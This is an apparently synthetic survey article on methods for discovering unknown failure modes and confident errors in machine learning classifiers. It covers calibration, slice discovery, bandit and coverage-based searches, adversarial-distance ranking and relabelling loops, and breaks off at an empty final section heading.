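# Finding unknown failure modes in machine learning classifiers

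## What an unknown failure mode is and why ordinary testing misses it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph as a cat or a dog, a web page as acceptable or hateful, or a chest X-ray as showing a disease or not. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, then measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. A failure mode is a recurring kind of error whose cases share a property or a cause. It is unknown if the developers did not anticipate it and have no test for it.

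*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with cats and dogs. Suppose every dog in the training images is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour then separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may rely on colour alone, even though noses and whiskers would have worked as well. A classifier that does so will label white dogs as cats with high confidence after deployment. If the developers drew their test set from the same collection of photographs, it contains no white dogs either, so the classifier may still get a perfect score.

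### Confidence and calibration

A classifier usually returns a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A neural network computes a raw score z for each possible label and converts these scores into values that add up to 1. The value for label k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j. The network predicts the label with the largest value and uses that value as its confidence. A confident error is a wrong prediction with confidence at or above a set threshold. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) writes these two conditions as y_p ≠ y and c ≥ τ, where y_p is the predicted label, y the true label, c the confidence and τ the threshold. Developers choose τ, so the number of confident errors depends partly on their choice.

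The confidence score is useful as a warning only if it matches how often the classifier is right, a property called calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every p, a share p of the predictions made with confidence p is correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Researchers measure the departure from this ideal with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

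Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were overconfident. Newer image models are often underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested one such model, ConvNeXt. It classified 86.2% of images in the standard ImageNet benchmark correctly, but its confidence was lower than its accuracy, giving an expected calibration error of 0.094. Rescaling the raw scores with a single fitted constant cut the error to 0.016. On badly corrupted images, however, such corrections could make calibration worse. The same rescaling raised the calibration error of another model, EVA, by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that starting from a large pretrained model seems to help calibration when inputs change.

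A well-calibrated classifier can still have failure modes, because calibration measures average accuracy over all inputs that receive the same score. Of 1,000 predictions at 0.95, 50 should be wrong, and the classifier is still perfectly calibrated if all 50 are white dogs. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) starts by recalibrating its classifiers so that inflated scores are not mistaken for systematic errors. Some of the remaining confident errors will still be due to chance.

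### Unknown to the model, or unknown to its developers

Researchers call a confident error an "unknown unknown". "Unknown" here means that nothing in the model's output distinguishes the error from a correct prediction. A low-confidence error is a "known unknown", because the low score is a sign that the label may be wrong. The term "unknown unknown" goes back at least to 2011, when *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, borrowed it from Donald Rumsfeld. The paper describes a system that paid people to find web pages a classifier would get wrong.

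But Attenberg and colleagues also ask whether there is a kind of hate speech that a filter's builders never considered and that is therefore unknown to people. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses "blindspot" in a similar way, to mean a subset of the data, united by a concept a person can understand, on which an image classifier does significantly worse, regardless of its confidence.

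A failure can be unknown to the model but known to its developers, or the reverse. Developers may know that a classifier fails on white dogs, yet it still makes confident errors on them. Or the classifier may give every foggy photograph a confidence of about 0.55 and get half of them wrong, without anyone noticing that fog is the common factor. Methods that choose which predictions to check, such as the search that Lakkaraju and colleagues tested on dog and cat images, look for failures unknown to the model, as does relabelling confident errors. Slice discovery algorithms and methods that describe failures in words mainly look for failures unknown to the developers. Searching outside the dataset can find both kinds. Beat the Machine paid people more for an error the higher the classifier's confidence, and the pages they submitted formed coherent areas of failure, not just isolated oddities.

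### How a good average can coexist with a bad slice

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a property; Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives photos of vintage cars as an example. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of 10,000 test images right, but only 60% of a slice of 200. It makes 80 errors in the slice and 420 on the other 9,800 images, so its error rate is 40% inside the slice and 4.3% outside it. Overall accuracy is barely affected by how well the classifier does on the slice. It would be 95.8% if the classifier got all 200 images right, and 93.8% if it got them all wrong.

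The usual criterion for an error slice, stated by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *GH-ESD*, is that its average error must exceed the average error on all the data by more than a chosen margin. Here the difference is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares examples that have an attribute with examples of the same class that lack it, so that a slice doesn't look bad just because it contains more of a difficult class. Neither comparison proves that there is a failure mode. Zhang and colleagues point out that noisy grouping alone can produce a high error rate.

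Developers can compute accuracy separately for groups they have on record. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a classifier for enlarged hearts that was 87% accurate on 22,281 chest X-rays, and between 80% and 94% accurate on groups defined by recorded facts such as age, race and the direction of the X-ray beam. The study then grouped the images using the classifier's predictions and the images' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent inputs, arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. Accuracy in the 15 resulting groups ranged from 61% to 92%, and the share of enlarged hearts that the classifier detected ranged from 10% to 98%. Some of this spread comes from using the predictions to form the groups, because a group made up largely of positive predictions will show a high detection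 rate whatever else its members share. Even so, recorded facts are an unreliable guide to where failures lie, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the same point about medical imaging in general.

Checking more predictions at random works poorly when the important cases are rare. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a filter that is 95% accurate on both hateful and harmless pages, where one page in a thousand is hateful. A random sample of 20,000 pages contains about 20 hateful ones, and the filter misses about one of them. To find it, the checkers also have to go through about 1,000 harmless pages that the filter wrongly flagged.

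Everyday practice does not make up for this. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would decide whether an image classifier was ready for use. Most formed an idea of what was wrong and went straight to a fix; only three tested the idea first. They often found the less obvious failures by chance while investigating errors they already knew about.

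### Where systematic errors come from

The simplest cause is that the training data contains no examples of a group, as with the white dogs, or too few. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) cites skin lesion classifiers that perform noticeably worse on darker skin because their training data held too few examples of it.

Another cause is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, documented one in a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, trained on a public collection of chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.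 A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube doctors commonly use to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the test cases for drains and found an AUROC of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Because 80% of the positive cases had drains, the overall figure mostly described performance on patients who had already been treated. The classifier did worse on untreated patients, for whom the condition is life-threatening.

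Newer models still have this problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models based on CLIP, a method that trains an image network and a text network together so that matching images and texts get similar embeddings. Five of the six did better on cases with drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained a simple classifier on the internal features of one of these models and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. This is less reassuring than it looks, because they split the negative cases by drain as well as the positive ones, so a drain could not help distinguish positive from negative cases within each group. Also, another classifier had generated the drain labels for the negative cases, and those labels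 were wrong in three of the five images they inspected.

Errors also become systematic when a classifier is used on inputs that differ from its training data, such as images from another hospital or scanner. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) trained classifiers on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on images from Stanford and three other collections. They grouped the images by how much of the signal is coarse structure and how much is fine detail, rather than by what the images show. AUROC varied more across these groups than across random groups of the same size and class balance, in some cases nearly twice as much, and neither visible features nor demographics readily explained the differences. Halimi and colleagues argue that such failures may not show up in embeddings, because training pushes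 a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to the label.

Ambiguous or careless labels also cause failures, and they make it harder to judge what counts as the classifier's error. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report on a set of limb X-rays that radiologists had marked simply as normal or abnormal. The radiologists had marked only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal. The classifier's AUROC on that disease was 0.76, against 0.91 overall, and it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the classifier and how much to the labels. One practitioner told Balayn and colleagues that a kitchen classified as a dining room no longer counted as an error once the reason for the confusion was clear.

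### What a developer has to work with

With a labelled test set, the classifier's errors are already visible, and slice discovery methods look for what they have in common. These methods can only find failures on the kinds of images in the test set, so they will miss a failure on white dogs if it contains none.

More often, developers have a large pool of unlabelled inputs, such as the pages a filter processed last month, and money to label some of them. The oracle is whoever or whatever supplies the true label on request, usually a person. The labelling budget is the number of labels the developers can pay for. Lakkaraju and colleagues set up their problem this way. They treat the classifier as a black box and search only among the inputs to which it assigned one critical class with high confidence. Their method needs confident errors to occur in groups and features that distinguish one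 group from another. They concede that without such features, no algorithm would do better than blind search.

A developer may also have access only to the model, and must then find or make the inputs. Developers cannot always rely on complaints to reveal failures. A bank learns of a missed fraud from its customer, but Attenberg and colleagues observe that an advertising firm may never hear about a hateful page that its filter passes.

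### Two approaches and three yardsticks

In the reactive approach, or relabelling, developers correct the labels on examples that the classifier got wrong and add them to the training data. This requires no theory of why the errors happened, but Lippmann and colleagues object that it addresses only failures that developers already have examples of.

In the hypothesis-driven approach, a person or a language model describes a kind of input that the classifier may fail on, such as "dogs with white fur", and then tests whether it does. The hypothesis can cover inputs that nobody has collected yet, but it can also be false.

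Coverage is the share of a classifier's failures, or of the inputs it will receive, that the discovered failure modes account for. It is hard to measure because nobody has the full list of failures. Researchers therefore plant failures in a classifier and score a discovery method on whether it finds them. Stanford AI Lab did this with 1,235 classifiers in 2022, and Domino, the best of the methods it compared, found 36% of the planted failures.

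Sample efficiency is the number of failure modes found or fixed per label, query or generated example used. It counts failure modes rather than errors, because a method that keeps finding the same kind of error can look efficient while it finds nothing new. For example, twenty white dogs that a classifier confidently mislabels are twenty errors but only one failure mode.

The remaining criterion is how well developers understand the failure they have found. In the study by Bissoto and colleagues, two groups had much the same description, support devices plus something unidentified, but the classifier detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Konforti and colleagues also distinguish identifying the group from explaining the cause. A developer who knows only that the classifier fails on white dogs may add white dogs to the training set without checking whether it also fails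 on black cats.

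## Choosing which confident predictions to check

A developer has a black-box classifier, a pool of unlabelled inputs and a budget of B oracle labels. The developer must choose the B inputs whose labels will reveal the most about where the classifier is confidently wrong.

The search usually covers only predictions of one critical class with confidence above the threshold τ, so every error it can find is a confident false positive. If the critical class is "cat", the white dogs are mixed in with many more real cats.

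### Why uncertainty sampling looks in the wrong place

Active learning means choosing which examples to label so that a classifier needs fewer labels to improve. The standard method is uncertainty sampling, which labels the inputs the classifier is least sure about. These may be the inputs with the lowest confidence, the smallest margin between the top two labels, or the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its confidence over the labels.

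Labelling the examples a classifier is least certain about works for training. *Large Classification-Risk-Optional Label Acquisition* (2026) reports that with a labelling budget of 10%, test error was 0.1851 when examples were chosen at random, 0.1710 when chosen by entropy and 0.1725 when chosen by margin. At 30%, the choice of rule made little difference.

Uncertainty sampling also finds many errors. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) describes it as more effective at finding them than methods based on how far an input departs from the training data or which parts of the network it activates. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked test inputs from most to least suspect and scored each ranking so that 1 means every error comes before every correct prediction. For an image classifier with 95.5% accuracy, a random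 order scored 0.528 and an order by confidence scored 0.942.

Uncertainty sampling checks the least confident predictions first, so it reaches the most confident errors last. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.55 and 1,000 at 0.95. It gets about 450 of the first group wrong and 50 of the second, and all 50 are white dogs. A developer who labels the 200 least certain predictions will find about 90 errors and no white dogs. If the developer discards everything below a threshold of 0.65, uncertainty sampling still starts with the least confident predictions that remain, just above 0.65, and works upwards.

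Liu and colleagues try to correct for this by comparing the finished network with 30 versions of it saved during training. An input moves up the ranking if the saved versions disagree with the finished network, or if the finished network's margin is small. On the same image classifier, this raised the score from 0.942 to 0.952. But someone who can only send inputs to a finished classifier has no saved versions to compare.

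### Searching described groups

Lakkaraju and colleagues published the first algorithm for finding confident errors in an unlabelled pool. It sorts the pool into groups of similar inputs, then decides, one query at a time, which group to sample from. Its aim is to maximise the total utility of the B queries, where the utility of querying input x is

u(x) = 1[o(x) ≠ c] − γ · cost(x)

Here o(x) is the oracle's label and c is the critical class. The first term is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. The cost lies between 0 and 1, and γ sets its weight. Lakkaraju and colleagues set γ to 0.2 and gave every image a cost of 1, so a confident error was worth 0.8 and a correct prediction was worth −0.2. For text, the cost rose from 0 for the shortest passage to 1 for the longest, because longer passages take a person more time to read.

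To form the groups, a standard algorithm first lists combinations of feature values that occur often in the pool. Each combination is a candidate description of a group, such as "contains the word *plot* and does not contain the word *dull*". Each candidate then gets a weight, which is low if the description is short and the inputs that fit it are similar to one another, and different from those in other groups, in both features and confidence.

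The goal is to choose descriptions that together cover the whole pool at the lowest total weight. This is the weighted set cover problem, which is too hard to solve exactly for large pools, so Lakkaraju and colleagues use a greedy method. They repeatedly choose the description that covers the most uncovered inputs per unit of weight, until the whole pool is covered. The total weight is at most about ln N times the minimum, where N is the number of inputs. An input that fits several chosen descriptions goes to the group with the nearest centre.

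The groups are defined partly by confidence, on the assumption that if two inputs have similar features, the same predicted label and similar confidence, the classifier probably labelled them for the same reason. So if one label is wrong, the other probably is too.

The next stage treats the groups as a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide the available plays between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far. The algorithm queries one random input from each group. After that it always picks the group with the highest value of

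average utility so far + √(2 log n / n_i)

where n_i is the number of queries made in group i and n is the number made in all groups. The square root is large for groups that the algorithm has hardly tried, so it keeps returning to them occasionally. It draws a random input from the chosen group, asks the oracle for the label and removes the input from the pool.

An ordinary bandit algorithm assumes that each machine's payout stays the same. Here a group can run out of errors, because each query removes an input. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore discount old results, both in the average and in the query counts. The weight of an earlier result is the number of inputs left in the group now, divided by the number left when the result came in. For example, a result from when 40 inputs remained has a weight of 0.25 once 10 remain. A result keeps its full weight until the algorithm queries the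 group again. Other bandit algorithms for changing payouts discount all old results by a fixed factor, which the user has to choose and which affects how well the algorithm works.

### How well the bandit search worked

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. Two had 10,000 sentences each, one labelled by sentiment and the other by whether the sentence was subjective. They removed some subgroups from the training half of each. For the third dataset, they trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon reviews of electronics and tested it on book reviews. For the fourth, they trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. They set the confidence threshold at 0.65 and the budget at 20% of the inputs above it.

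They first checked whether the grouping concentrated the errors, since a bandit gains nothing if errors are spread evenly across groups. They measured this by the entropy of the errors' distribution across groups, which is lower when a few groups contain most of the errors. It was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. For comparison, entropy falls by a third, from 3 bits to 2, when errors are spread evenly over four groups instead of eight. So the grouping narrowed the search considerably but did not isolate the errors.

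They then compared the total utility of each search with that of an ideal search that always queries the group with the highest expected utility. Given the same groups, their bandit came closest to the ideal on three of the four datasets, while a bandit with a fixed discount did slightly better on the Amazon reviews. The complete method also beat random selection, uncertainty sampling and two methods that pick the inputs least like the training data, even though those two need access to the training data.

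On the image data, three of the groups were white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The bandit queried the chihuahuas often until none were left, and it also queried the brown dogs often. It queried the white cats less, because the classifier had seen white cats in training and mostly labelled them correctly. Each group came with the image patches that defined it, so a developer could see what the images had in common without having to work it out from a list of individual errors.

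### What the search takes for granted

The method depends on the two conditions mentioned earlier, that confident errors cluster and that the searcher's features distinguish the clusters. If the errors are scattered at random, finding one doesn't help the searcher find the next.

Errors can also cluster in a way that the features do not capture. Suppose the searcher knows only the file size and date of each photograph. White dogs will then make up about the same share of every group. When the oracle reports a white dog, the algorithm raises its estimate for that group, but the next photograph from the group is no more likely to be a white dog than one from any other, so the search is no better than drawing at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem that no search method beats another when averaged over all possible problems. A method can do better only if the problem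 has structure it can use.

The searcher can use different features from the ones the classifier relies on. For example, the cat and dog classifier relied on colour, but a searcher could group the photographs by breed. With modern networks, the searcher would probably use embeddings, but these may not always be good enough. Halimi and colleagues argue that training can remove some of the relevant variation from them.

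Some of the tests may have made this assumption easy to meet. Bansal and Weld (2018) rebuilt the datasets for *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* because the originals were not public. To bias the sentence data, they trained a decision tree on it and removed all the training sentences in one of its leaves. A failure created this way is easy to describe in terms of the features the tree used, but real failures may not be.

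### Rewarding coverage instead of a count

Bansal and Weld mainly object to the utility function, which values every error equally apart from the cost of labelling. A twentieth white dog counts for as much as the first example of a new failure mode, so the function rewards a bandit for staying in a group where it has found many errors. In their version of the image test, the training data contained no black cats, so the classifier labelled some cats as dogs. The first five errors that the best bandit policy found were mostly tabby cats near a cage.

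They raise two further problems. Five nearly identical errors get the same score as five varied ones, although the varied ones show more about how far a failure mode extends. An error on a very rare kind of input also counts as much as an error on a common kind, although the common one will do more harm in use.

Their alternative scores the whole set of discovered errors S by how well it covers the pool:

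U = sum over all x in the pool of c_x · max over q in S of sim(x, q)

Here c_x is the classifier's confidence on input x, and sim(x, q) is the similarity between x and a discovered error q. This similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls exponentially with distance. For each input in the pool, U counts only the most similar discovered error. If the search has found no errors, U is 0.

An example pool has eight inputs in two clusters of four, all with confidence 0.8. Similarity is 0.9 within a cluster and 0.1 between clusters. For simplicity, an input's similarity to itself is also 0.9. Two errors from the same cluster score 0.8 × (4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) = 3.2, while one error from each cluster scores 0.8 × (8 × 0.9) = 5.76. A plain count of errors is 2 in both cases. Bansal and Weld's measure sets self-similarity to 1, which gives scores of 3.36 and 5.92.

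In the same example, the first error scores 3.2. A second error from the same cluster adds nothing, while one from the other cluster adds 2.56. In general, a new error never adds more to a set of discovered errors than it would have added to a subset of that set, so the utility is submodular. Finding the best set is intractable, but this property guarantees that a greedy search, which always takes the error with the largest gain, reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

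That guarantee applies only to a search that already knows where the errors are. A real search has to estimate this, so Bansal and Weld multiply the gain from each input by the estimated probability that it is an error. They begin with an estimate based on the classifier's confidence and update it for each cluster as labels come in:

new estimate = (λ · first estimate + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + queries made in the cluster)

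If the first estimate is 0.2, λ is 5, and three of five queries in the cluster reveal errors, the new estimate is (1 + 3) / 10 = 0.4. The guarantee no longer holds when errors are estimated rather than known, because any query may turn out to be a correct prediction and add nothing.

Bansal and Weld report that their search came "within 60.9%" of an upper bound, meaning that it achieved, on average, 60.9% of the utility of a greedy search that knew where all the errors were. The figure was 74% on the Amazon reviews, 63% on subjectivity, 59% on sentence sentiment and 48% on the images. Even that greedy search may miss the best possible set, so the share of the true maximum could be lower.

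Their search scored 24–46% higher than the bandit, but only their search was designed to maximise coverage. The bandit even scored below uncertainty sampling. A later study of repeated relabelling and retraining used both searches as baselines.

### Errors that the confidence score already predicts

In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) object to both methods. A perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on 35% of the predictions it makes at confidence 0.65. Finding 35 errors in 100 such predictions confirms that the confidence scores are accurate and may reveal nothing else. This is a serious concern with a threshold of 0.65, because the pool includes many predictions whose confidence scores already indicate doubt.

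Maurer and Bennette also found a flaw in the coverage formula. It multiplies similarity by the confidence of the inputs near an error, not by the confidence of the error itself. A low-confidence error surrounded by confident predictions can therefore score well, even though such errors are easy to find. Maurer and Bennette then ran 1,000 trials on each of the four datasets, with 100 queries from a sample of 1,000 inputs in each trial. Plain uncertainty sampling achieved higher coverage than the coverage search on all four datasets, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had found. Maurer and Bennette attribute their result to the large number of errors that uncertainty sampling finds, but they do not explain why the earlier results differed. The advantage of the coverage search evidently depends on details of the set-up.

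Their remedy is a utility function borrowed from the problem of deciding where to build warehouses or other facilities:

W = sum over q in S of log(1 / (1 − c_q)) − average over all x in the pool of the distance from x to the nearest error in S

The first part of the formula rewards each error according to the classifier's confidence in it. The reward is about 1.05 for an error at confidence 0.65, 3.0 at 0.95 and 4.6 at 0.99. If the confidence scores are accurate, a person would expect to check 1/(1 − c) predictions at confidence c to find one error, which is 20 predictions at confidence 0.95. The reward is the logarithm of this number, which keeps the search from using its whole budget on extremely rare errors. The second part penalises a set of errors if much of the pool is far from all of them.

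Like Bansal and Weld, they choose queries greedily, but they estimate the probability of error with a logistic regression on the input's features and the classifier's confidence. They refit the regression after each label.

Maurer and Bennette compare searches with different aims using the standardized discovery ratio, which is the number of errors found divided by the number expected from the confidence scores (the sum of 1 − c over the queried inputs). In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions at 0.95, a random sample should give a ratio of about 1. A search that queried only the 50 white dogs would find 50 errors where 2.5 were expected, a ratio of 20. So the ratio can reveal a failure mode in a classifier that is well calibrated overall. With few queries, though, chance has a large effect. Twenty random predictions at 0.95 should contain one error on average, but about one such sample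 in 13 will contain three or more.

The four searches had similar ratios on the two sets of sentences, where the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold. On the Amazon reviews and the images, the classifiers were more overconfident at higher confidence, and the new search typically did best. Its median ratio on the images was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit and uncertainty sampling.

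### Using small changes to the image

In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti apply the same ratio to classifiers they have already recalibrated. Their search looks for images that the classifier would label differently after only a small change, a warning sign that the confidence score does not include.

For each image, their method starts from a heavily altered version that the classifier labels differently, then moves it towards the original in small random steps, as long as the label stays different. The method needs access only to the classifier's labels. The average difference in pixel values between the final version and the original measures how easily the prediction flips.

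Since less confident predictions may flip more easily, the researchers fit a curve that gives the expected difference at each level of confidence. The adversarial distance is the observed difference minus the expected one. A strongly negative distance means the prediction is more fragile than others of similar confidence, perhaps because the classifier is relying on an unreliable cue. The search sends images with such predictions to the oracle first. Ranking the images requires no labels, but it does require running the classifier many times on each one.

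The three test classifiers failed for different reasons. The cat and dog classifier was trained without any images of black cats. The classifier that labelled faces as male or female was trained on colour photographs but tested on grey ones. The third, which separated shoes from other footwear, overfitted because it was trained for too long. On the cat and dog images, the search found about four times as many errors as the confidence scores predicted after 20 queries, and more than twice as many after 50. The bandit, coverage, uncertainty and random searches all found about as many as predicted. On the grey faces, even those searches found nearly twice the predicted number, because recalibrating on colour photographs had not corrected the classifier's overconfidence on grey ones.

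Uncertainty sampling and the coverage search still found more errors in total, mainly by checking less confident predictions. The comparison with random search is more informative because both methods checked images of similar confidence, and adversarial-distance search found more errors. The first six errors it found on the cat and dog data were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which fits the absence of black cats from the training data. Its advantage shrinks as the most fragile predictions run out, so Bennette and colleagues suggest starting a longer search with it and then switching to another method.

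They also found that all the searches spread their queries about equally widely over the pool, and took this as evidence that none gets stuck in one cluster of errors. But their measure covers all the queried images, including those the classifier got right. It also compares images by their raw pixels, so two white dogs photographed against different backgrounds can count as far apart. The result therefore doesn't show that the searches found equally varied failure modes.

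### Counting patterns instead of errors

Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, search for recurring failures. They link two inputs if each is among the other's nearest neighbours in an embedding, then remove all the inputs that the classifier gets right. A connected group of at least M remaining errors is a failure pattern, and isolated errors count as noise. The user sets how much evidence a pattern needs by choosing M and the number of neighbours.

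Their search asks for labels in batches of 25. After each batch, it uses a Gaussian process to estimate how likely each unlabelled input is to belong to a pattern that the search has not yet confirmed. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that makes predictions for new inputs from results on similar ones. Here, inputs are similar if they have similar embeddings and the classifier has given them the same or similar labels. An error therefore raises the estimates for similar inputs, and a correct prediction lowers them. Once the search has confirmed a pattern, it treats all the errors in that pattern as correct predictions, which lowers the estimates for similar inputs and directs the search elsewhere.

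A determinantal point process then selects the next batch. This is a way of choosing sets that favours items unlike one another. It scores a set by the determinant of a matrix built from the items' similarities. For two inputs with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.99 when s is 0.1. Nguyen and Nguyen use the matrix

L = ϑ · S + (1 − ϑ) · P

where S contains the similarities and P contains the estimated probabilities. With ϑ at 1, the search only looks for variety. With ϑ at 0, it simply takes the 25 inputs with the highest estimates.

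The tests used 15 datasets adapted from the collection that Stanford AI Lab built to evaluate Domino. The table shows the average share of failure patterns found for a given budget, and how much of the pool had to be labeled before each search found its first pattern.

| Search | Patterns found, 10% budget | Patterns found, 20% budget | Share labelled before first pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only (ϑ = 0) | 24% | 33% | 11% |
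| Equal mix (ϑ = 0.5) | 17% | 31% | 16% |
| Variety only (ϑ = 1) | 0% | 7% | 36% |
| Random | 1% | 6% | 33% |
| BADGE (active learning) | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| Coreset (active learning) | 0% | 2% | 44% |

The two active learning methods did worse than random choice. Nguyen and Nguyen suspect this is because such methods are designed to refine the boundary between classes, while the task here is to find clusters of errors. The search based only on variety did about as badly as random choice, because it made no use of the labels already collected. The search based only on estimates did slightly better overall than the equal mix of the two, perhaps because treating confirmed patterns as solved already directs the search to other patterns. When most errors belonged to patterns, however, the equal mix found 52% of the patterns with a 20% budget, against 38% for estimates alone. The results varied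 a lot between datasets.

Even the best version missed two-thirds of the patterns after labelling a fifth of the pool. The researchers could calculate this only because they had all the true labels. A developer would need another way to estimate how many patterns remained undiscovered. The test also favours the researchers' search, because the search and the definition of a pattern both use closeness in the same embedding. Nobody checked whether a person would see anything in common among the errors in a pattern.

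### Guided search since 2025

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to generative models. It also uses a Gaussian process, but first fits it to results from earlier evaluations. Language models tend to fail on some of the same questions, so these results help predict where a new model will fail before anyone has checked its answers. From a pool of unlabelled questions, *ProEval* keeps those on which failure seems likely and picks the one where the Gaussian process is most uncertain whether the model will fail. This is different from the model's uncertainty about its own answer.

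Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 100 queries per run. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps of reasoning, 48% of the questions the guided search chose exposed a failure, compared with 17.3% of randomly chosen questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 30% and 7%. The guided search needed three or four queries to find its first failure, while random search needed about nine to twelve.

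However, the failures that the guided search found were less varied. It scored about 0.7 on both sets of questions, compared with 1.0 for random search, on a measure of how widely the failures' embeddings spread. The guided search covered topics slightly more evenly than random search, so it was not stuck on a single subject. Still, the number of separate failure modes it found probably rose by less than the number of failures. The experiment also had no confidence threshold, so it does not show how well the method finds confident errors.

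Uncertainty sampling becomes useful again when annotators are asked whether an example belongs to a particular slice, instead of what its true label is. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start with data whose true labels are already known. They train a second, small classifier to recognise the slice and ask an annotator about the examples it is least sure about. These lie near the edge of the slice, where an answer is most helpful.

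The researchers tried this on online comments labelled for toxicity, using the internal features of the language model Llama 3.1. A small neural network identified comments in a slice called "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy after 250 annotations out of a possible 12,504. A simpler classifier using the same features reached only 81.0%, with 3,500 annotations. Slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, took only a few hundred annotations to recognise, probably because their members share obvious words. The researchers had defined all these slices in advance and supplied some annotated examples at the start, so the method shows how far a suspected failure mode extends but does not find one that nobody has thought of.

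## Relabelling misclassified examples and retraining

After retraining the classifier on the corrected errors, the developer can look for the errors that remain, relabel them and retrain again. In the cat and dog example, the next classifier would be trained on correctly labelled examples of white dogs, even if nobody had worked out that fur colour was the problem.

### Hard-example mining and product feedback

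Computer vision researchers have done something similar since at least the mid-1990s. A face detector examines many patches of each photograph, and almost none of them contain a face. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces the usual remedy for this imbalance to Sung and Poggio, who started with all the faces and a small random set of background patches, then repeatedly added the patches that the detector mistook for faces. For support vector machines, an older type of classifier, a version that also drops easy examples provably reaches the same solution as training on all the data. The version for other models has no such proof, and developers usually run it only once.

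Shrivastava and colleagues removed the separate rounds. Their neural network assesses about 4,000 regions from two images, discards regions that largely overlap a harder one, and trains on the 128 it currently gets most wrong. With one network, average precision on a standard detection test was 2.4 points higher than with hand-set rules for choosing regions. But hard-example mining draws on labelled data, so it cannot reveal a kind of input that nobody collected.

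Deployed products supply new inputs. In *AutoNLU*, Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues (2021) describe a Facebook system for correcting a voice assistant that misread requests, for example by classifying "play baby shark" as music instead of media. From about a million requests, they took the 10,000 on which the model was least confident. Of these, 5,620 belonged to failed tasks, compared with 1,394 in a random sample of the same size. This method, uncertainty sampling, tends to miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. In a separate labelled test, only 27% of the model's errors had a confidence below 0.5.

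User complaints are another source of misclassified examples. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's internal assistant, which uses a language model to route each question to one of seven specialised components. Over three months users gave 495 answers a thumbs-down, or about 2% of queries if the usual weekly volume held. The team traced only 26 of the 495 to routing errors, such as sending a question about vacation days to the component for public holidays. They used such errors to fine-tune a much smaller router, which reached 96% accuracy and responded 70% faster. The team warns that few users give feedback and that those who do rarely explain what was wrong.

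### The case for the loop

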